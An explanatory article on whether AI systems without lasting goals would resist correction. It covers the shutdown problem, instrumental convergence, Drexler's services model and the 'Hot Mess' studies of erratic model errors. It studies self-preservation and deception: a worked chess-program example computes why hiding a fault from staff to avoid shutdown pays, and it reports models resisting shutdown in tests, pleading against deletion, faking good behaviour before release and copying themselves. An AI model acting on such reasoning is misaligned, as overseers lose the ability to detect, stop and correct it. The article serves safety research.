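# Correctability of Failures by AI Systems Without Persistent Goals

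## The claim that AI mistakes without motives can be corrected

The few-chances premise is that society will have few or no opportunities to learn from and repair a serious failure of advanced AI. It is part of a wider argument that AI systems more capable than people could cause a permanent catastrophe, such as human extinction or the loss of human control over events. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed this argument over about two decades.

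The premise matters because people have made most technologies safe by learning from failures. When planes crashed and rockets blew up, engineers worked out why and built better ones. If AI failures can be corrected the same way, a catastrophe would take a long run of failures that nobody acted on. Otherwise, the first serious failure could leave nobody around to study it.

### Where the case for catastrophe needs few chances

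The premise's place in the argument is easiest to see in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which sets out six claims about the years to 2070: (1) It will become feasible to build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand how power over people would affect those plans. (2) There will be strong incentives to build them. (3) It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive. (4) Some systems, once in use, will seek power and cause very large damage, for which he suggests a threshold of a trillion dollars. (5) The power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (6) This will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

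The few-chances premise does its work between the trillion dollars and the disempowerment. People who have just lost a trillion dollars to misbehaving software will presumably want to do something about it. Carlsmith lists product recalls, new laws, international agreements and changed safety standards, and he thinks that such measures could well be enough. The argument reaches its conclusion only if they are not. (He put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later, and called the first figure highly unstable.)

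Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the same case in three steps, none of them specifically about correction. The lack of second chances is implicit in her last step, where AI systems with bad goals take the future away from humans, either by destroying humanity rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources. Rapid destruction would leave no time for correction, but the gradual route needs a further explanation of why people would watch the problem grow for years and fail to fix it.

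The usual explanation for why an AI's failures would be hard to correct is that the AI would resist. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that an AI will resist attempts to change its final goals once it is running, so "we'll get only one chance" to choose them well. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay where it is. The same contrast, with oil spills added, appears in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). But none of these works measures how much of the difficulty would remain if the AI did not resist.

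### The second-chances argument

That leaves room for an obvious reply. If the trouble with AI is that it fights back, then an AI with nothing to fight for should be ordinary engineering trouble. Spelled out, the reply has four premises:

1. A system without persistent goals has no reason to protect its mistakes.
2. People will notice and fix mistakes that nothing protects.
3. So society gets second chances.
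4. So such systems do not threaten permanent catastrophe.

Carlsmith comes close to stating this claim. He grants that AI systems that do not seek power may do a lot of harm, but argues that this harm is more easily limited by the power they already have, and that they will not try to keep that power when people try to stop them. He therefore expects that people would probably notice and correct such a problem before it became existential, or at least finds it hard to explain why they would not. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study mathematically whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will still accept it in a similar one. They also claim, more narrowly, that an AI that seeks power in other ways but does not resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would shut it down as soon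 as they noticed.

The hedges in both versions matter because a failure that is hard to explain can still happen, and damage that ends when somebody notices it can be any size before then. The two versions also describe somewhat different systems, since an AI could have lasting aims and still accept shutdown. The four-premise version is blunter than either, so it is easier to test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues most forcefully that people will have few chances to correct AI mistakes, and Bostrom shares this view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there will be second chances in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025.

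### What it means to have no persistent goal

A persistent goal is one that a system keeps across tasks, sessions and copies, and that shapes what it does about its own future operation. An episode-bound goal is one that a system pursues only within a single task or run. Grace's example of a short-term goal is winning a timed game of chess. A player who cares most about winning the current game should not use its limited time to acquire resources to invest in better chess.

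An AI system with only episode-bound goals can be very capable. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, as a planner in the full sense. He adds in a footnote that something can plan skilfully once it has a task, yet have no objectives between tasks. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that reliably tidies a house. It would tend to make the house tidy without tending to look for new and strange ways to do so.

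Resistance to correction is behaviour by an AI system that makes a failure harder to detect, stop or repair because correction would thwart the system's aim. This definition excludes other obstacles to correction, such as badly documented code or a manager who hides a bad test result. The link between persistent goals and resistance is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any aim.

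### The gap between no resistance and successful correction

Suppose premise (1) is true, and a system without persistent goals has no reason to protect its mistakes. Premise (2) still does not follow, because it depends on the people around the system: whether they are looking, whether they understand what they see, and whether they can act on it in time. Similarly, a burglar who would not resist arrest may never be caught if nobody discovers the burglary.

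The argument also needs the premise that resistance is the main thing that prevents correction. Carlsmith's own comparisons count against treating this as a general law. To explain why powerful AI leaves so little room for trial and error, he compares it to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads. He grants in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, although they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. So self-replication can use up society's chances to correct a mistake even when there is no motive behind it. But most software mistakes do not replicate, and the virus example does not show how often the premise fails for AI.

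The claim that a system's existing power limits the harm it can do is similarly imprecise. The limit is reassuring for a chatbot that recommends films, but less so for a system that already runs a hospital's drug orders. A system can hold that position without having sought it, because people may have given it the job.

The dispute depends on how much of the difficulty of correcting AI comes from resistance. If nearly all of it does, the few-chances premise barely applies to systems that do not resist, but if other obstacles account for much of it, the premise could still be true even if no AI system ever defends itself.

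### Correctable failures and corrigible agents

The words "corrigible" and "correctable" are easy to confuse, but they describe different things. "Corrigible" describes an agent that accepts correction and cooperates when people intervene. Soares and colleagues introduced the notion to the field in 2015, and Gunter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that building such agents was still an open problem. "Correctable" describes a failure that the people on hand can fix with the knowledge, authority and time they actually have.

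A failure can be correctable even if the AI system is not corrigible, and a corrigible system can still cause permanent damage. Carlsmith imagines a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. The laboratory can easily correct this failure without the system's cooperation. A perfectly corrigible assistant that deletes the only copy of an archive will stop as soon as anyone tells it to, but stopping it does not restore the archive.

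A stricter definition of good shutdown behaviour, which Gunter and colleagues take from Carey and Everitt, shows how quickly the question moves from the agent to its surroundings. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- it always shuts down on request;
- it makes sure that somebody issues the request whenever carrying on would do more harm than good;
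- shutting it down is never harmful.

Obedience alone guarantees only that a system will shut down when asked. People need the right information to be sure of asking when they should, and whether shutdown is harmless depends on what else has come to rely on the system. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their simpler definition allows an agent to delay shutting down, or to influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it does shut down later. They can require shutdown to be harmless, but only by stipulating that no other kind of shutdown counts as safe.

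### The correction cycle

The correction cycle has five steps: detect the failure, trace its cause, stop the failure, repair the damage, and prevent a repeat. The order can vary, since operators often shut a system down before they know what went wrong. Carlsmith uses "correction" more narrowly, to mean noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from getting any, and treats the wider social response as a feedback loop that follows.

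A full correction needs all five steps, so its probability is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance that one step succeeds, given that the steps before it did. If every step has a 90 percent chance (an invented figure), the cycle succeeds about 59 percent of the time. Resistance by the AI would lower several of these probabilities. They would be higher without it, but its absence would not guarantee that any step succeeds.

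This is less damaging to the second-chances argument than it may look, because people may be able to try again after a cycle fails. If each round has a 59 percent chance of success, three independent rounds give about a 93 percent chance of at least one success. The argument therefore requires only that society survive the rounds that fail and that the rounds be reasonably independent, so that whatever defeated the first attempt does not also defeat the next two.

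An everyday bug shows how each step of correction can go wrong even when no person or system resists it. Suppose a hospital's payroll program rounds overtime down at the wrong point in a calculation, so night staff lose a few pounds a month.

Nobody detects it for a long time, because the sums are small and vary from month to month, and the payslips look plausible. When a nurse does complain, a clerk adjusts her pay by hand and closes the ticket. Real tools also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the health-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of the inputs in training had been whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so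 the tests had in effect included the answer.

Once enough nurses have complained, the payroll office has to trace the cause. It suspects the new timesheet system because that changed most recently, but the fault is in older shared code whose author left years ago. A programmer can at least read that code line by line. A large machine-learning model may have no faulty line to find, because developers choose the design and the training process, and the resulting model is, as Carlsmith puts it, in many respects a black box.

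An office that finds a bug in its payroll program on the afternoon before payday may let the program run, even though the program would not resist being stopped. The office would rather pay some people slightly wrong amounts than pay nobody.

The next step is to repair the damage. Back pay for current staff is easy to calculate. But some staff have moved away, and several years of tax and pension records are based on the wrong figures. One porter lost his flat after falling behind on his rent, and paying him the missing overtime does not get it back.

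Preventing a repeat is the step people most easily believe they have finished when they haven't. A programmer may fix a rounding error in overtime pay but overlook the same error in holiday pay. Six months later, an administrator may restore the server from a backup older than the fix. Carlsmith warns that a developer who penalises an AI system for lying may similarly teach it to avoid only the lies that people can catch. People can also fail to act on a correct diagnosis, as in his example of climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021.

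## Why a system without lasting goals would not resist correction

The second-chances argument begins with the claim that a system without persistent goals has no reason to protect its mistakes. This reverses an older and better-known claim, that a system with goals nearly always has one. Whether resistance to correction disappears along with the goals depends on how goals produce it.

### How a goal gives a reason to resist

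In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example is a chess robot. In a talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that a robot can't play chess once somebody has switched it off, so a robot that values playing chess will try to prevent this. He later condensed the argument into one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

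The same reasoning applies to changing the robot's goal. If its owners reprogram it to play checkers, less chess will get played, so the change is a loss by the robot's current standards. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests that for software, keeping its current goal matters even more than survival. A program can move between machines and make exact copies of itself, so it may have little reason to protect any one copy as long as the others pursue the same goal.

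A small example shows how the incentive works. Suppose a chess program plays on a website, and its goal is to win as many games as it can this year. It has a fault that sometimes crashes the opponent's computer, which counts as a win. (All the numbers are invented.) If the staff leave the program alone, it will win 10,000 games. If they find the fault halfway through the year and switch the program off, it will have won 5,000. The program puts the chance of this at 30 percent, so it expects

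0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 8,500 wins.

Now suppose it can hide the fault. This costs it 100 wins but cuts the chance of discovery to 10 percent, so it expects

0.9 × 9,900 + 0.1 × 4,900 = 9,400 wins.

Hiding the fault is worth 900 wins. More generally, an agent of this kind gains by resisting whenever

(reduction in the chance of correction) × (loss to its goal from correction) > (cost to its goal of resisting).

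For the chess program, the left side is 0.2 × 5,000, or 1,000 wins, and the right side is 100. The program would also resist a milder correction. If the staff planned to retrain it halfway through the year to play prettier chess, and it would then win 2,000 fewer games, the left side would be 0.2 × 2,000, or 400 wins, which is still more than 100.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied how to build an agent without this incentive, which they called the shutdown problem. One approach is to give the agent a fixed score for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but the right score is hard to set. If the chess program gets 5,000 points for shutting down, it will still hide the fault. If it gets 12,000, it will try to get the staff to press the button. It then expects 10,600 points if it does nothing, and 11,790 if it gives up 100 wins to frighten the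 staff enough that they are 90 percent likely to press it. To give the program no reason to influence the staff either way, the score for shutting down must equal the 10,000 points it would get if left alone.

Soares and colleagues also rejected simply penalising the agent for deception. A penalty leaves the incentive to deceive in place, so the agent has reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty does not cover.

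### The step that fails when the goal ends with the task

Now suppose the program's only goal is to win the game it is playing. The staff may still find the fault in June and switch the program off, but today's game will be over by then. Being switched off would not set back its goal, so the left side of the inequality is zero, and resisting is not worthwhile if it has even the smallest downside. This holds even if the program is just as good at chess as before and can predict that the staff will switch it off.

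The argument fails only at the claim that correction makes the system's goal harder to achieve. In effect, the program already has the balance that Soares and colleagues tried to create by adjusting a score, because it can achieve its goal equally well whether or not anybody presses the button in June.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley includes the same condition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that Thornley makes six assumptions about how an agent chooses. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the future it expects without the press, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the future it expects afterwards. The theorem predicts neither behaviour for an agent that has no preference between the two futures.

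Bostrom's original case for self-preservation starts from the same condition, that an agent has "some final goal that extends some way into the future". Premise (1) is therefore compatible with instrumental convergence. One can believe that nearly every agent with lasting goals would resist correction and still accept that an agent without them has no such motive.

### Whether capable systems need lasting goals

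Premise (1) would be much less interesting if it applied only to weak systems. Omohundro's account suggests that it does, because he defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks this is the wrong model. In a 2018 conference talk, he argued that people should base their ideas about superintelligent AI on existing AI systems rather than on extrapolations from human thinking. His alternative, usually known as the services model, treats advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a bounded job, rather than as one agent with its own plans.

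Drexler gave a fuller explanation in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). Evolution keeps the organisms that survive and reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else animals do. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's own survival is not one of those tasks. He argues that the usual result is "responsive agency", in which the system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or role.

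Drexler accepts that companies will want systems that remember things and build up skills, but he thinks knowledge can persist without a self that tries to persist. For example, many copies of a system can share updates based on their pooled experience, and no individual copy needs to last. He also notes that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. This challenges Omohundro's example of the chess robot, because Omohundro assumes that a robot built to play chess will want there to be more chess.

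Large projects may not need AI systems with lasting goals. Drexler proposes organising AI systems much as people organise large undertakings. Some systems would draft alternative plans for people to choose from, others would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others would monitor the results. A project could last for decades even if no single AI system had it as a goal.

In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version clarifies that he accepts the argument for instrumental convergence when systems act on final goals rather than merely reason about them, a condition he thinks people often forget. He also says his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they need to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs avoid this.

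That is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence makes lasting goals inevitable, but it doesn't establish which designs companies will choose. Drexler himself lists several ways goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour could arise, including reinforcement learning, deliberate design choices and the pursuit of profit.

Part of the disagreement is about what "goal-directed" means. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives twitching the top score, but that is no reason to expect it to stop anyone from unplugging it. So we learn very little about whether a system will resist correction by showing that its behaviour fits a utility function.

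In her counterarguments to the case for AI risk, Grace distinguishes strict from looser senses of "goal-directed". In the strict sense, a goal-directed system always does whatever best serves one utility function, given its beliefs. In looser senses, it just tends to get certain things done. Her tidying machine made of reflexes is goal-directed only in a loose sense. Businesses will pay for AI systems that get things done, but that doesn't mean they will end up with systems that try to control everything that might affect a single goal.

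The opposing view is that a system able to complete long and difficult tasks must keep steering towards a result as obstacles come up, and that this is much of what it means to want something. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an online essay, presents this view but includes the concession that language models do not seem to have preferences that are coherent over time, unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to give them some.

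A model may have no lasting goals when it is released, but a customer can give it a memory, a bank account and a standing instruction to grow a business. If the combined system keeps pursuing that aim across sessions, premise (1) no longer applies to it. Whether a system has persistent goals therefore depends partly on how people use it, and can change without anyone retraining the model.

### Whether lasting goals reliably produce resistance

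Some philosophers doubt that lasting goals lead to resistance as reliably as Omohundro and Bostrom suggest. If they are right, society may also be able to correct some goal-directed systems after they fail.

One objection is that an agent doesn't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that being a billionaire might help him too, but he won't try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. To show that an agent would resist correction, one has to consider everything it values and everything it would give up by resisting.

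The chess program was easily led to hide its fault because it had only one goal. Suppose it also disvalued deceiving the staff as much as losing 1,500 games. Hiding the fault would then lose it the equivalent of 1,600 wins and gain it only 1,000, so it would not hide the fault. Nobody has shown that real systems with lasting goals will have such an aversion to deception, or that it will be strong enough, but the general argument for instrumental convergence doesn't show that they will lack one.

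In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove resistance to correction mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives rewards for visiting them. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, whereas staying on gives it access to many states. Roughly speaking, if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, more of the arrangements favour staying on than shutting down.

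Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep in slightly different ways. By the same counting method, most agents should choose to go to Dreamland. If that is right, people can avoid the danger by offering agents Dreamland instead of shutdown. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument no longer supports its conclusion.

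Thorstad also questions why the shuffled rewards should matter. An agent acts on the values it has, and its training may make some values much more likely than others.

Gallow grants that an AI system might end up with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that, if it chose rationally, we should not think it more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, since that would delay the milk. But he does find a bias towards choices that keep more choices open later and towards preserving its present desires.

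The bias towards preserving desires could make such a system harder to correct, because correcting it may mean changing what it wants. Gallow's results are therefore more reassuring about switching an agent off than about retraining it. He also does not address premise (1), since he assumes for the sake of argument that the system has desires.

### Obstructive behaviour without a lasting goal

A goal that lasts only one episode can still give a system a reason to avoid interruption. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that a chess program whose only purpose is to win the game has a reason to avoid being turned off during the game. Suppose the program has a 90 percent chance of winning if nobody interrupts it, and a 30 percent chance that the staff will notice its fault and switch it off before the game ends. Its overall chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent. If hiding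 the fault lowers its chance of winning an uninterrupted game by two percentage points but cuts the risk of interruption to 10 percent, its overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.88, or about 79 percent, so it hides the fault.

A program whose goal lasts for only one game has no reason to resist correction after the game ends, so staff can inspect it between games. If they inspect it only during games, it may hide the same fault each time, and they would have trouble distinguishing this from a plan to hide the fault all year. The length of the task also matters, because a system with a single eleven-month task has a reason to avoid interruption for all eleven months, which may be longer than people can wait.

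A short-term goal also does not limit the harm a system might do to protect that goal. The one-game program can lose only one game, so it will not give up much of its chance of winning to stay on. But if its goal includes nothing besides winning, it may do enormous harm to people, as long as that harm does not affect the game.

A system can also copy self-protection from people. Drexler points out in his revised essay that language models learn from text full of people who value their continued existence and seek power and resources, and that some contexts can activate these patterns. A model might plead with an operator not to delete it because characters in such situations usually talk that way. Drexler argues that these learned patterns depend more on context, and are easier to change, than drives that organise everything a system does. That seems plausible, but imitated resistance can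 still do damage if the model can act on it. In shutdown tests from 2025 and 2026, some leading models kept working or otherwise acted to avoid shutdown. Thorstad recounts that researchers disagree about whether this shows a real tendency to resist or mostly reflects unclear and conflicting instructions.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the system's task is to shut itself down. A badly designed learning process may start to treat the steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves, not just as useful for that task. The system then has an incentive to stay on and keep taking those steps. This resistance comes from a mistake about what counts as success, and whether it amounts to a persistent goal depends on whether the system carries that mistake from one run to the next.

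A thermostat can undo people's changes without wanting anything. If a technician opens a window to cool an overheated server room, the thermostat may turn up the heating. Similarly, a script that restores a computer's settings from a stored copy every night will bring back a fault that an engineer fixed during the day. This isn't resistance to correction in the sense defined earlier, because the script does not act to protect an aim. If the engineer disables the script, it will not look for another way to restore the old settings, whereas a capable agent with a goal to protect might.

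### What the absence of lasting goals rules out

Some kinds of resistance advance an AI system's goals only after its current task is over. The system might behave well during testing so that its developers release it, and pursue its real aim later. It might hide a fault for months, store copies of itself in case somebody deletes the original, gather resources to prevent a future shutdown, or try to pass its goals on to its successor. A system without persistent goals has no reason to do any of these things, so premise (1) holds for them. These kinds of resistance make the usual arguments for AI catastrophe so worrying, because the system can improve its defences while people are still working out what is wrong.

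As stated, though, premise (1) is a little too strong. A system whose goals last only for one episode can have a reason to protect a mistake until its task ends, and a system can also obstruct correction through imitation or simply because of how it works. How often a system obstructs correction may depend on how consistently it behaves from run to run. The people and organisations that use a system may also defend it for their own reasons.

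These cases are consistent with the narrower premise that a system without persistent goals has no reason to protect its mistakes beyond the current task.

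## Whether AI errors are consistent or erratic

A model that resists shutdown in one run may accept it in the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 the same multiple-choice question about disconnection 30 times, and it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most erratic in their data. Such answers give little sign of a settled aim to stay on. Erratic behaviour also matters for correcting errors in general, because people need different methods to find an intermittent error than one that appears in every run.

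### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same when the model attempts the same task again, and variance is the part that changes:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a test:

Error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

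A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means all its errors are inconsistent.

The paper mainly calculates the split with a method based on logarithms, but it reports similar patterns with the Brier score, which is easier to work out by hand. The Brier score treats an answer as a list with one number per option, so on a four-option question the answer A is (1, 0, 0, 0). Squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its average answer.

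Suppose the right answer is A, and Model 1 always answers C. Its average answer is (0, 0, 1, 0), so its squared bias is 1² + 1² = 2. Its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

Model 2 answers A half the time, B and C 20 percent of the time each, and D 10 percent of the time. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), so

Bias² = (1 − 0.5)² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34

Variance = 1 − (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.66

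The total error is 1, so the error-incoherence is 0.66. In this example, the variance is also the chance that two runs of Model 2 give different answers.

Bias in this sense does not require a goal. Model 1 may answer C every time just because its training data contained a false claim.

### The Hot Mess experiments

In the summer of 2025 the researchers tested Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The models answered science questions from the GPQA test, general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, and questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. The models also repaired real software in SWE-bench, a test that checks each repair automatically. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity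 to the prompt as well as chance.

The clearest result was that, across the models and tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions a model took.

Harder questions usually take longer, so length might just be a sign of difficulty. To check this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its error-incoherence was much higher. This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes models erratic, since some questions may have one plausible answer that is quick to reach and several that take longer. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

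Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at about the same rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly for the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

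The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. But these models always chose the most likely next step, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place, and the variance came only from differences among the 4,096 starting points.

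Averaging several answers made errors less erratic. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If Model 2 averaged ten answers, its variance would fall from 0.66 to 0.066, but its squared bias would stay at 0.34. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because people usually cannot reset the world between attempts. A company cannot, for example, send a payment ten times and keep the best result.

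### The forecast of industrial accidents

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures may look "more like industrial accidents" than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train into a system by mistake. Those goals could come to account for most of the error, because a more capable model gets better at whatever its training rewards.

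If the forecast is right, it supports the first premise of the second-chances argument, because a distracted system is not defending anything. But the experiments measured answers to test questions, and it is unclear how much those answers reveal about goals.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, argues that the paper's results reveal very little. Error-incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many, so a model that almost never fails can still score as very incoherent. RobertM also distinguishes being unable to do something from being inclined to do something else. For example, a small model that fails to reach the lowest point of a surface is not trying to reach a different point.

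The researchers accepted some of this criticism in the comments on RobertM's post. They agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated the implications for alignment, and they revised the blog post. But they defended the forecast, because they expect measured trends to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. They also denied that they had ignored deceptive systems. A deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome that people do not want, so its errors would count as bias.

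That is true if the test measures the outcome in question. But a deceptive system that answers science questions correctly while waiting to be released would add nothing to bias or variance on GPQA.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a perfectly coherent agent may give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. A person who doesn't care whether they have tea or coffee may choose differently each morning and still have firm goals. So the consistency of a system's answers, including its mistakes, is only weak evidence of whether it has persistent goals.

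### Model size and the choice of measure

RobertM and the researchers also disagree about whether larger models make more erratic errors. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that coherence stays the same or improves with size. One of the researchers replied that two of the three main comparisons clearly show the opposite trend. But one of those two is a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by either intelligence or coherence. Because it records people's impressions, it is weak evidence about how software fails.

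Graham and colleagues found a problem with the measure. Whenever a model's most common answer is right, the paper's main formula counts nearly all of the model's error as variance. They calculated that a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

The Brier version has the same tendency. If a model gives only two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, its error-incoherence on that question equals the proportion of its answers that are right. The same two models would score 0.89 and 0.11. A model's score can therefore rise as it improves, even if its answers change less often from run to run.

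Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models can be more consistent overall even if a larger share of their few remaining errors is erratic. For someone deciding whether to trust a second run, the rate of disagreement is more useful than that share.

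This objection is weaker against the result about length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longest, which should tend to lower their error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose with length. Variance also rose in absolute terms, not just as a share of the error.

### Consistency in newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Opus 5 and Fable 5 from 2026. They asked each model 175 short, clear questions 20 times each. The questions had high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another AI model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The models almost always took the same position each time, averaging about 1.06 positions per question.

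A version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure code did much worse, averaging about 2.4 positions. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. So a customer who retrains a consistent model on a narrow task may end up with an erratic one. Mixing ordinary data into the narrow training restored consistency in the few cases Graham and colleagues tried.

These tests do not repeat the experiments on length, because the questions were short and most of the newer models had their reasoning switched off. The result about length therefore still rests on models from 2025. The tests also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so a model that gave the same dangerous advice 20 times would get a perfect score.

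*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models using software tools on 19 tasks. The models usually chose the same tools in the same order but entered different details into them. Only consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success, so much of the other variation was harmless.

### Catching and tracing the two kinds of error

Staff can often catch an erratic error by running the task again and comparing the answers. If Model 2 gives a wrong answer, an independent second run has an 82 percent chance of giving a different one, and the chance that at least one of two further runs differs is about 97 percent. A disagreement gives staff a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show which answer is right. This check would never catch Model 1's errors. Asking a different model might, although different models often share errors.

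Erratic errors are much harder to trace. Suppose an AI system deletes the wrong file once in every 100 runs. An engineer who repeats the task 30 times has only a 26 percent chance of seeing the error again, and would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance. After trying a fix, the engineer would need about 300 clean runs to rule out the old failure rate with similar confidence. If each run takes an hour and changes real files, few organisations will do this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that it is also harder to audit whether a system followed the rules when it takes a different route each time.

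Engineers may learn more from the failed run if they have a full record of it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, proposes experiments to find out what went wrong. Suppose somebody told the system at the start that a folder held the only copy of an archive, and it deleted the folder an hour later. The engineers can replay the run and repeat the warning just before the deletion. If the system now leaves the folder alone, it had probably lost track of the warning. If nobody had warned it, they can let it ask for more information before it acts, to see whether it had failed to check. If it deletes the folder in both tests, the fault may lie in how it weighs the harm. The post predicts that lost information explains most erratic errors on long tasks, but reports no results from these experiments.

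A consistent error is easy to reproduce, so engineers can study it and see whether a fix works. But somebody has to suspect it first, and each new run repeats the same result, which makes it look correct. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes an AI poker player that wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the rule for when to raise, and then its decision. In 217 of the 218 cases where the decision broke the rule, it played too cautiously. Playing more hands would not average this mistake out. People could find it only because the system's decisions contradicted its stated rule.

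Similar checks can work on questions to which nobody knows the answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models' probability estimates were consistent with one another. For example, a model's estimate of the chance of rain should match the one implied by its estimates for windy and calm days. Some models kept breaking this rule in the same ways when the researchers reworded the questions, so asking again would not have removed the errors. But answers that broke the rule badly were two to five times as far from the truth as answers that fitted it, so a large mismatch can serve as a warning. The method works only when an error conflicts with something else in the model's output, so Model 1 will pass if it has also learned a set of false facts that all support C.

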